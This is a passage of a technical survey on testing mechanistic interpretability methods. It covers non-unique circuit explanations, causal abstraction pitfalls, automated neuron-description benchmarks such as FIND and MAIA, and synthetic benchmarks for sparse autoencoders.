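Comparing outputs doesn't distinguish the two networks. Neither does deleting neurons and measuring accuracy, because setting any one of the four neurons to zero makes exactly one of the four answers wrong. Comparing activations does, since the input (1, 1) turns on a neuron in the gate network and none in the detector network. Swapping activations also works. If the experimenter runs each network on (1, 0) but gives its first neuron the value it has on (0, 1), the gate network still outputs 1, because *n* is 0 on both inputs. In the detector network, d₁ drops from 1 to 0, and so does the output. "OR and not AND" is therefore a wrong description of the detector network, although it correctly describes XOR.

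Reading OR off the activations would be weaker evidence. This is impossible in the detector network, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations. In a transformer, however, the residual stream carries the inputs along, so a probe might recover OR even if no later layer used it.

The gate network has a second correct description. If the reader takes *n* to be NOR, the network computes "not (NOR or AND)". This fits every activation and every swap as well as "OR and not AND" does, because the two differ only in which value of a neuron the reader calls 1. An answer key that lists only one of them would wrongly fail a method that gave the other.

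### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network pass the usual criteria. They used a network small enough to try every circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and trained it on XOR.

Their first approach went from circuit to algorithm. They deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid gate assignments each.

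They then started from the algorithm, taking two formulas for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. A group passed if interchange interventions on it gave the output that the formula predicted for every pair of inputs. Groups passed for both formulas, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, so a network with less spare capacity may allow fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

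These counts exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and the first four use the same cut-offs for every neuron and differ only in which gates they name. One neuron, for example, receives a NAND and a NOR, and is labelled either "NAND or NOR" or a copy of NAND. The two labels give different outputs only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input produces. An experimenter could create that case by taking NAND's value from a run on (1, 1) and NOR's from a run on (0, 0), and this intervention would probably rule out some of the readings. Some of the circuits may also be the same circuit with irrelevant variables added. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output gives a new circuit that is just as faithful.

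A network with redundant parts can have more than one right answer. In their dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which two nodes each copy the input and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with either node, or both, always gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between the two that use a single node.

Interventions distinguish the circuits. If the input is 1 and the experimenter sets the first node to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of the second node, but the circuit with only the first node predicts 0. The circuit with only the second node makes the same mistake when the experimenter sets that node to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every case.

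By this standard, ACDC's one-head circuit is wrong. The direction of patching also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 result that, in an OR-like circuit, replacing original activations with corrupted ones finds only the output, while restoring the original activations in a corrupted run finds all the parts.

### When the translation does the computing

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually search for a way to translate the activations first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. It swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back, and adjusts φ until the outputs match those of a proposed algorithm. In the original version of DAS, φ could only rotate the activations.

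Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, then under certain conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. One condition is that no layer maps two different inputs to the same activations. Another is that the activations of each layer can be set to produce any output. Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough φ can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and select activations that lead to the required output. The XOR networks above break the first condition, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations inside the gate network. This is why their activations could rule out descriptions.

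Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with random weights, using the indirect object identification task and an algorithm that first works out the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible φ, the algorithm matched the models perfectly, although a random model can't do the task. This failure meets the five conditions about as well as any in the literature. Users of DAS want to know what the network computes, a random network doesn't run this algorithm, and the same φ would be just as flexible on a trained network.

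Two results show limits to this freedom. On another task, one algorithm never got above about 50% with any kind of φ, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a φ that was too small. On the name task, the match collapsed when the test sentences used names that weren't in φ's training data, so this test would have exposed the match as false.

The usual reply is to allow only linear translations. With those, the match on the name task became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's ability at the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on which class of translations is allowed. It also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have found small recurrent networks that do. Sutter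 and colleagues recommend the linear restriction when there is reason to think the features being studied are represented linearly.

The restriction helps, but it is not enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but that no other part of the model reads. Suppose the neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a separate direction for grammatical number is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. A linear φ can replace these two values with their sum and their difference (number minus gender). "Man" then has a sum of −1.5 and a difference of 0.5, and "woman" has a sum of 0.5. If we replace only the sum for "man" with the sum for "woman", the sum and the difference are both 0.5. Converting back gives a number value of 0.5, which is plural, so the model writes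 "the man are". The intervention wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

Their experiments used linear maps to find such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Matching an algorithm under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* requires that a representation carry information about a property and that the system use it. The gender neuron meets only the first requirement.

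### The clock and the pizza

An answer key can also record the wrong algorithm when a task has several good solutions. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers add numbers modulo *p* much as people read a clock, by placing each number at an angle on a circle, adding the two angles and reading off the result. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them use a different algorithm.

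The second algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 2. The midpoint between 7 and 9, which also add up to 4, lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. The network only has to find which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. This fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself, so the networks use several circles with different spacings.

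The two algorithms give a possible answer *c* these scores, where *w* sets the spacing on the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on a circle. For a network whose attention was fixed to be uniform, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores from each of three circles, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A standard transformer followed the clock formula. Both networks were fully accurate, so a tester who assumed the clock would have marked a method wrong for correctly reporting the pizza in the first network. Zhong and colleagues found that weaker attention or a wider network favoured the pizza. Only about a third of their fully accurate one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles.

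Other tasks show the same variety. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, all 100% accurate at tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest circuit that carried this information had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

How different the clock and pizza algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates and the groups together single one out. A method that reported this scheme would be right about both networks, but its report would match neither "clock" nor "pizza" in an answer key. The tester has to decide beforehand how detailed an answer must be.

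### Which answers should earn credit

A tester could accept only the simplest answer that passes. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this rule still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable as long as they help people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. By this standard, "OR and not AND" and "not (NOR or AND)" are equally good descriptions, since people could use either for the same purposes. But passing circuits aren't all equally good. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained through different but defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable in function, so users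 can't assume that any circuit they get will serve their purpose.

The recorded program for a compiled transformer is right by construction, because the compiler wrote the weights from it. But another program may describe those weights equally well. A method that returns the recorded program therefore passes, but if it returns something else, the tester has to compare that answer with the network before counting it as a failure.

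The fairest scoring gives credit to any answer that correctly predicts what the network does under interventions, including interventions the method never used. This makes the test easier to pass, though sometimes only slightly. For the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR, and only four of them matched the network under swaps. A method that picked one of the 56 at random would pass about 2% of the time if only one recorded formula counted, 7% if all four matching formulas counted, and every time if computing XOR were enough.

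The test quickly gets worse at rejecting wrong answers once the tester also lets a method choose its own translation φ, and if φ is flexible enough, even a random network passes. The tester should therefore fix the allowed translations in advance, score on unseen inputs and run the same procedure on a randomized network. This scoring also requires an answer that predicts the effects of interventions, which is harder to get when two SAEs split the same activations into different features, or when two sentences describe one neuron in different words.

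The choice of inputs also affects how many rival answers there are. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A tester who uses only questions the model answers confidently will have fewer rival answers to judge.

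## Known functions as tests of automated neuron descriptions

Researchers can check a circuit edge by edge, but many different sentences can correctly describe the same neuron. Testing automated descriptions therefore requires a fair way to score them as well as functions with known behaviour. Scoring the descriptions has turned out to be at least as hard as building the functions.

### How a neuron gets its label

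*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer et al., 2024) presents a typical method for image networks. From a large collection of photographs, the method selects those that excite a neuron most, along with crops of the regions responsible. One model captions each picture, and GPT-3.5 uses the captions to write five candidate descriptions of what the pictures share. An image generator then draws ten new pictures for each candidate, and the method favours the candidate whose pictures excite the neuron most. For example, if the strongest photographs all happen to show sharks in blue water, new pictures of sharks and of empty blue water can show which of the two the neuron responds to.

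The procedure in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) is shorter. A model receives the five samples that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a one-sentence description. It then receives new samples, some that activate the neuron and some picked at random, and marks which ones fit the description.

For language models, OpenAI researchers introduced another score in 2023. A language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

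### Why strong activations make a poor exam

Most studies with human raters show them only the inputs that most excite a neuron and ask whether the description fits. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the problem with this method using six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to the first three, so the right description is "pet". The table scores four descriptions in three ways. Recall is the share of the exciting pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of the fitting pictures that excite the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and excite the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

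| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that excites the neuron shows an animal. The usual study shows raters only those pictures, so they never see the bear, which doesn't excite the neuron. The study therefore measures only recall and can't penalise a description for being too broad. Precision alone has the opposite problem, since "cat" gets a perfect score despite being too narrow.

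### FIND and its functions

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) replaced neurons with functions they had built. The benchmark has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model.

The numeric functions are formulas such as *ax* + *b*, |*x*| or a sine wave, with randomly drawn parameters. About 15% add or multiply two formulas. Similar shares have random noise in every output, use a small neural network in place of the formula, or are corrupted on part of the range, where values close to the function's average replace the outputs.

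Among the string functions, 30% perform one operation, such as reversing a word, and the rest perform several in sequence. For example, reversing "apple" and then replacing *a* with *b* gives "elppb".

Vicuna-13B, an open language model, computes the outputs of the 275 imitation network parts. For 140 of them, the model is asked whether a word is related to a concept such as road transport, and the output is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Another 60 respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or botany, as many real neurons do. The last 75 apply a fact, such as the capital of a country, and 50 of these have a built-in exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

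The method under test has no access to a function's code and can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Schwettmann and colleagues tried this with an agent, a language model that decides which experiment to run next. In one run, GPT-4 tried random words on the road-transport function and got 0.98 for "car" and close to 0 for "dog" and "house". It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.001), "bus" (0.98) and "boat" (0.0004), and concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles. For comparison, a version without experiments described each function from ten fixed words, two of them related to the concept, and a combined version gave the agent those ten words to start from.

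For numeric functions, the agent also writes code *g* that should reproduce the true function *f*. It succeeds if

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1, for *x* from −128 to 128

For string functions, the code's output must exactly match the function's on test strings. A judge model scores descriptions in words. It reads the description and three examples, one from the function described and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits the description. It answers ten of these questions per function, and guessing would get a third right on average.

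| Functions | Scored by | GPT-4 agent | GPT-4, ten fixed words | GPT-4 agent starting from the ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | | |
| Strings | Judge | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts | Judge | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | Judge | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

These results are for 2023 models. GPT-3.5 did worse on every function type, and Llama-2 often invented a function's outputs without running it. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and that the descriptions capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details.

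### A missed interval that costs nothing

The scores probably understate how often the agents missed details. For example, |*x*| could be corrupted between 20 and 30 so that its outputs there are all close to 64, the function's average. An agent that misses this and reports "the absolute value of *x*" would still pass. At *x* = 25 its description predicts 25 and the function returns about 64, but the interval covers only 10 of the 256 units in the range. The average squared error is about 60 and the average of *f*² is about 5,600, so the ratio is 0.011, far below the limit of 0.1. FIND's finite intervals are 5 to 20 units long, and for this function even the longest one keeps the ratio below 0.05 wherever it falls. Corrupting the whole positive half would give a ratio of 0.14, so the agent fails only if it misses something very large.

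The formula also makes functions with a large constant easy to match, because it divides by the average of *f*² and not by how much *f* varies. For 2 sin *x* + 20, an agent that answers "always 20" has an error of about 0.005 and passes, even though its answer omits the sine term.

Schwettmann and colleagues print one complete session with a numeric function. The function is 9.7 for inputs up to about 4, falls between about 4 and 8, and stays at 0.7 after that. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and received 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported that the fall lies between −6 and 0, even though these values showed the correct range. The session still counts as a success because the code GPT-4 wrote has an error of only about 0.04.

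The judge's questions can similarly fail to detect that a description misses an exception to a fact. Only two of the ten questions come from the exception. Suppose the description is "gives a country's capital", and the judge must choose between "Peru: undefined" and two pairs such as "ruby: red". It may well pick Peru because it is the only country, although the description is wrong about it. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the agent almost always missed the exception, and that functions with an exception scored slightly higher than functions without one. Asking GPT-4 to compare two descriptions directly worked no better, since it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same.

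### MAIA and neurons made from object detectors

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that uses GPT-4V to study image networks. MAIA writes short programs that find the 15 images in a dataset that most excite a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. For instance, it can add antelope horns to a picture of a horse to see whether a neuron responds to the horns.

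One test set consists of 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions are known. Each is an object detector given a text instruction, and its activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is in the image. Some respond to a single concept (stripes), some to either of two (trains or instruments), and some to a concept only if another is present (a dog, if there is a leash). The concepts come from people's annotations of real neurons.

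Human judges saw a neuron's true label and two descriptions of it, and picked the description closer to the label. In 73% of trials, they preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an older model that describes a neuron in one pass from the images that activate it most strongly. Human experts with the same tools as MAIA described about 21 of the neurons, a quarter of the total. The judges preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, which is effectively a tie with so few neurons.

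A judge comparing two descriptions has to choose one even when both are wrong, so a preference shows only which is better. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore also tested whether the descriptions predict activations. GPT-4 turned every description into ideas for images that should or should not activate the neuron. It then matched each description with the seven ideas from the common pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'.

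An incomplete description can still do well on this score. If the neuron responds to trains or instruments and the description is just "trains", the seven image ideas that match it best are all trains, and all excite the neuron. The description scores lower only if another method has mentioned instruments, so that pictures of them end up among the seven that match it worst. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on the methods themselves suggesting relevant images. They warn that MAIA needs supervision, because it tends to confirm its first guess and to draw conclusions from few samples. The image generator also sometimes produces images that don't match its instructions.

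### Testing the scoring rules

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned the pets example into two checks that a scoring rule should pass. Each starts from a neuron, its correct description and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels check removes a random half of the fitting inputs from the list, as "dog" leaves out some of the pets. The extra-labels check adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as "animal" includes the bear. The altered list is worse in both cases, so its score should fall. They count a rule as passing if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They ran the checks on real neurons in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

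The table gives the results on real neurons for 11 of the 18 rules. Correlation appears twice because many researchers save money by computing it on a mixture of random inputs and inputs that strongly activate the neuron.

| Scoring rule | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
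| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Correlation, strong and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |

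No other rule clearly passed. Most failures occur because neurons often respond to very few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to 8 inputs out of 10,000. A description that misses 4 of them is still right about 9,996 inputs, so accuracy falls by 0.0004, too little to notice. If the description instead includes all 8 and 8 that the neuron doesn't respond to, accuracy falls by 0.0008. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

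Mixing strong and random inputs hides extra labels for a similar reason. If a neuron responds to 0.2% of inputs and the description wrongly covers another 0.2%, a sample of 25 random inputs contains none of the wrongly covered inputs about 95% of the time. The 2026 procedure that marks fresh samples probably has this weakness too, even though it uses F1, because random samples seldom include near misses such as the bear.

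MAIA's score for predicted images is close to a difference in average activation, a measure that fails the missing-labels check. The score is therefore biased towards narrow descriptions, as the trains example suggests.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. Oikarinen and colleagues add a known-answer test of the rules themselves. Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for one class, so they used each rule to score every neuron in that layer against the right class name and many wrong ones. A perfect rule would rank all the right pairs above all the wrong ones and score 1. Correlation over all inputs did best, averaging 0.88, and recall scored 0.67. The test assumes, for example, that the "espresso" neuron responds to espresso and not to the cup. An error there would hurt every rule, so it probably has little effect on the ranking.

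### The same agent on real neurons

In a second study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared five description methods on real neurons, using correlation over all inputs. They took 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers and paid people to mark which images fit each description. Marking every image would have cost about $600 per description, so they chose 90 images per neuron with a formula that favours informative ones, then corrected the correlation estimate for this selection.

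The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which can greatly lower a correct description's score when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show lizards, and a neuron responds to exactly those. A typical rater marks 87 of them and also 1,287 images without a lizard. The ratings for "lizard" then have a correlation of about 0.21 with the neuron's activations, instead of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the problem by combining the ratings with an image model's estimate of how likely each image is to contain the concept.

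Linear Explanations, which chooses a concept from a fixed list to fit the neuron's whole range of activations, came first with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which also uses a fixed list, got 0.16. Three other methods, including MAIA and the one by Bai and colleagues, got about 0.12. Two of the researchers had developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, and the image model that helps with the ratings also guides Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations still came first when the researchers left the image model's estimates out of the correction, though its lead was small on one of the two classifiers.

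MAIA matched human experts on synthetic neurons but did no better than simpler methods on real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA focuses too much on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so its descriptions are too specific to cover the weaker ones, and that the quality of its descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. The first problem has little effect on a synthetic neuron with one clean concept, because its strong and weak responses have the same cause.

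### Failures that count

GPT-4's failures on simple numeric functions come closest to being decisive. The agent could query any input without penalty, and its instructions included a warning that the function might behave differently on some interval. The recorded answer can't be wrong because it is the function's own code, and any code with the same outputs gets full marks. The scoring is so lenient that a failure means a large error. Misreading its own measurements would do as much harm if the agent were studying a real neuron. But these failures count only against GPT-4 with this prompt. They don't refute the idea of using an agent that runs experiments, and a newer model would need to be tested separately.

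The agent scored poorly on concepts largely because it started with ordinary words like "apple" and "car", which give no clue when the concept is *The New York Times* or spiders. Anyone describing a real neuron can start from a dataset, and giving the agent ten starting words raised its score from 0.56 to 0.89. The low score for string code is also weak evidence of how well the agent would label neurons, since nobody expects a single neuron to reverse a word, and the judge's score for the same functions was 0.82.

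Some of the recorded answers are also doubtful, because Vicuna has to simulate the functions they describe. On average it scored words related to the concept 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08. But for "hiking", related words averaged only 0.38, and for "the relationship of an element to its class", unrelated words averaged 0.71. An agent that described this last function as responding to nearly everything would probably fail the test, even though its description would be correct.

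The judge model seems to cause few errors. Given the true description, it picked the right example at least 95% of the time. It had trained on the true descriptions of these functions, so that figure is weak evidence of how well it judges unfamiliar wording. But on GPT-4's descriptions of 25 functions of each type, its scores for concepts and facts had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with those of human judges.

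A judge's scores can be more misleading when the answer key is itself somebody's interpretation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent explained the parts of six language-model circuits that researchers had already analysed, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to a published one. The answer key labelled one attention head "previous token". When Haklay and colleagues checked that head on 150 texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported something else may have been right. The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had also apparently memorised the published answer for at least one circuit. Memorisation is less of a risk with FIND, because its generator can produce new numeric and string functions for every test.

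### What a pass leaves open

A method can pass on a function with two concepts after finding only one. If FIND's test words are split evenly between the concepts, a description that names only one leads to correct answers on half the questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of about 0.67. That is twice the chance level, and FIND's example descriptions count as successful if they beat chance.

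Real neurons are harder to describe than known functions because they may respond to more than two things, and with different strengths. In an automated comparison on one classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues found that Linear Explanations reached a correlation of 0.18 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. A single label therefore leaves out much of a neuron's behaviour, and even four or five leave most of it unexplained. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page, reports that scores in OpenAI's 2023 work fell steeply as the network being explained got larger, a drop that no one could have predicted from a set of clean functions.

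Some neurons may have no sensible description. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises MAIA and similar methods for ignoring this possibility. Every function in FIND and every synthetic neuron in MAIA's tests has a correct description, so neither test shows whether a method would report finding no description. Testers could add functions with random outputs and count how often a method still returns a confident label, much as Méloux and colleagues did with probes on a random network.

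Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of necessary skills and think the ultimate test is whether descriptions help people do something with a real model. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on a classifier of dog breeds that had learned to rely on backgrounds. From 50 informative neurons, MAIA picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier built on those 22 classified 84% of images correctly when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73% for the original and 71% for 22 neurons picked at random. That is better evidence of usefulness than a tie with experts on synthetic neurons, though it comes from one small dataset with an obvious flaw. Oikarinen and colleagues expect such agents to do better on SAE features, which mix fewer meanings than neurons do.

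## Synthetic features and random networks as tests of sparse autoencoders

A description of an SAE feature is only useful if the SAE has found something the network represents. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers usually judge an SAE by indirect signs, such as how accurately it rebuilds the activations and how easily a language model can describe its features. To test whether these signs are reliable, researchers build activations from features they choose, or train SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

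### How an SAE works

An SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of strengths *z*, then uses the strengths to build an approximation ĥ:

z = f(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The matrix *E* is the encoder, *D* is the dictionary of directions (also called the decoder), *b* and *c* are constants, and *f* sets most strengths to zero. In the original version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The λ term charges for every strength above zero, so the SAE uses few directions at a time.

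The method rests on the superposition hypothesis that features overlap because they outnumber the dimensions, but only a few are active on any input. Suppose a two-dimensional activation can contain the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could then be either 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) or 2 × (0.6, 0.8). The SAE is penalized for the sum of the strengths, which is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it tends to use the single feature. That is the wrong answer if (1, 0) and (0, 1) were active together, but under the hypothesis this is rare.

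SAEs differ mainly in how they choose which strengths to keep.

| Type | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative strengths to zero and charges for the rest |
| TopK | Keeps the *k* largest strengths for each activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest strengths across a batch of activations, so that *k* is only the average |
| JumpReLU | Learns a separate threshold for each feature |
| Matryoshka | Usually works like BatchTopK, but the first directions must also rebuild the activation on their own |
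| Matching pursuit | Picks the best-fitting direction, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left |

### Three thousand features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, then added them up in random combinations with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct settings, 3,200 directions and 20 active, which nobody would know for a real model. They counted a true feature as matched if its cosine similarity with the closest SAE direction was above 0.8.

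When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and the other two did about as badly. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. This result is a positive control because it shows that the data contain enough information to find the features and that an SAE can represent them.

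In a more realistic version, the most common features were active 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. For some uses, these percentages understate how well the SAEs did. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that found exactly those 43% would cover nearly everything in a typical activation, but it would miss rare features, such as one that marks a behaviour the model rarely shows.

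A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations from wrong directions because it has many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, enough to explain 12% of its squared length. The next direction can explain a similar share of the remainder, so twenty well-chosen wrong directions could probably explain more than two-thirds of the variance.

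### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger testbed with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of the features, 10,880 form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, so "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Features with the same parent cannot be active together, like "dog" and "bird" in text about one animal. Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest.

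Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give their SAEs only 4,096 directions, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer directions than the model has features. They measure recovery with two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE direction with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The F1 score treats each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature.

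Several patterns that researchers had seen in language models appeared here too:

- Matryoshka SAEs found the best features, although they rebuilt the activations poorly.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations best but had poor features.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost equally well.
- Allowing more active features raised recall and lowered precision.
- Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples beat every SAE, with an average F1 of 0.974 against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

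The classifiers show that a linear detector can recover these features from the activations, so superposition hasn't destroyed the information. But they are a weaker positive control than TopK was in the smaller test, because they were trained with labels and an SAE has to find the features without them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more by using these accidental overlaps, but their MCC and F1 fell.

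Picking directions one by one can hide a wrong direction in an SAE. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both active with strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1). The SAE has both true directions and a wrong one, (0.71, 0.71), and may use two of the three. Matching pursuit picks the wrong direction first, with strength 1.41, and reconstructs the activation perfectly. A TopK SAE whose encoder uses the same directions computes all the strengths at once, picks the wrong direction and one true one, and reconstructs about (2, 1). Training to reduce this error can push the TopK SAE to drop the wrong direction, but matching pursuit has no error here to correct.

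### What synthetic activations leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when features really are directions, the case it was designed for, is unlikely to work on a real model. This easy-case argument holds only if the testbed is no harder than a real model in the respects that matter.

The 100-dimensional test is probably harder in one respect, because its features are more crowded. By the formula in *SynthSAEBench*, a typical feature in that test has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbor. The figure in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate would match a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since their features are independent and real ones aren't. But real features may also be much less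 crowded, which would make them easier to find.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench. In their runs with 20 active features, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worst, with an average cosine similarity of 0.31 between true features and their closest SAE directions, compared with 0.64 for TopK. This conflicts with the results of the benchmark's builders, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found Matryoshka SAEs the best of five types, though they didn't include TopK in their main comparison. The recovery measures differ slightly, which might explain the low numbers but doesn't obviously explain the reversed order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the training of JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs to suit the synthetic data, so the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found may come partly from their own training settings.

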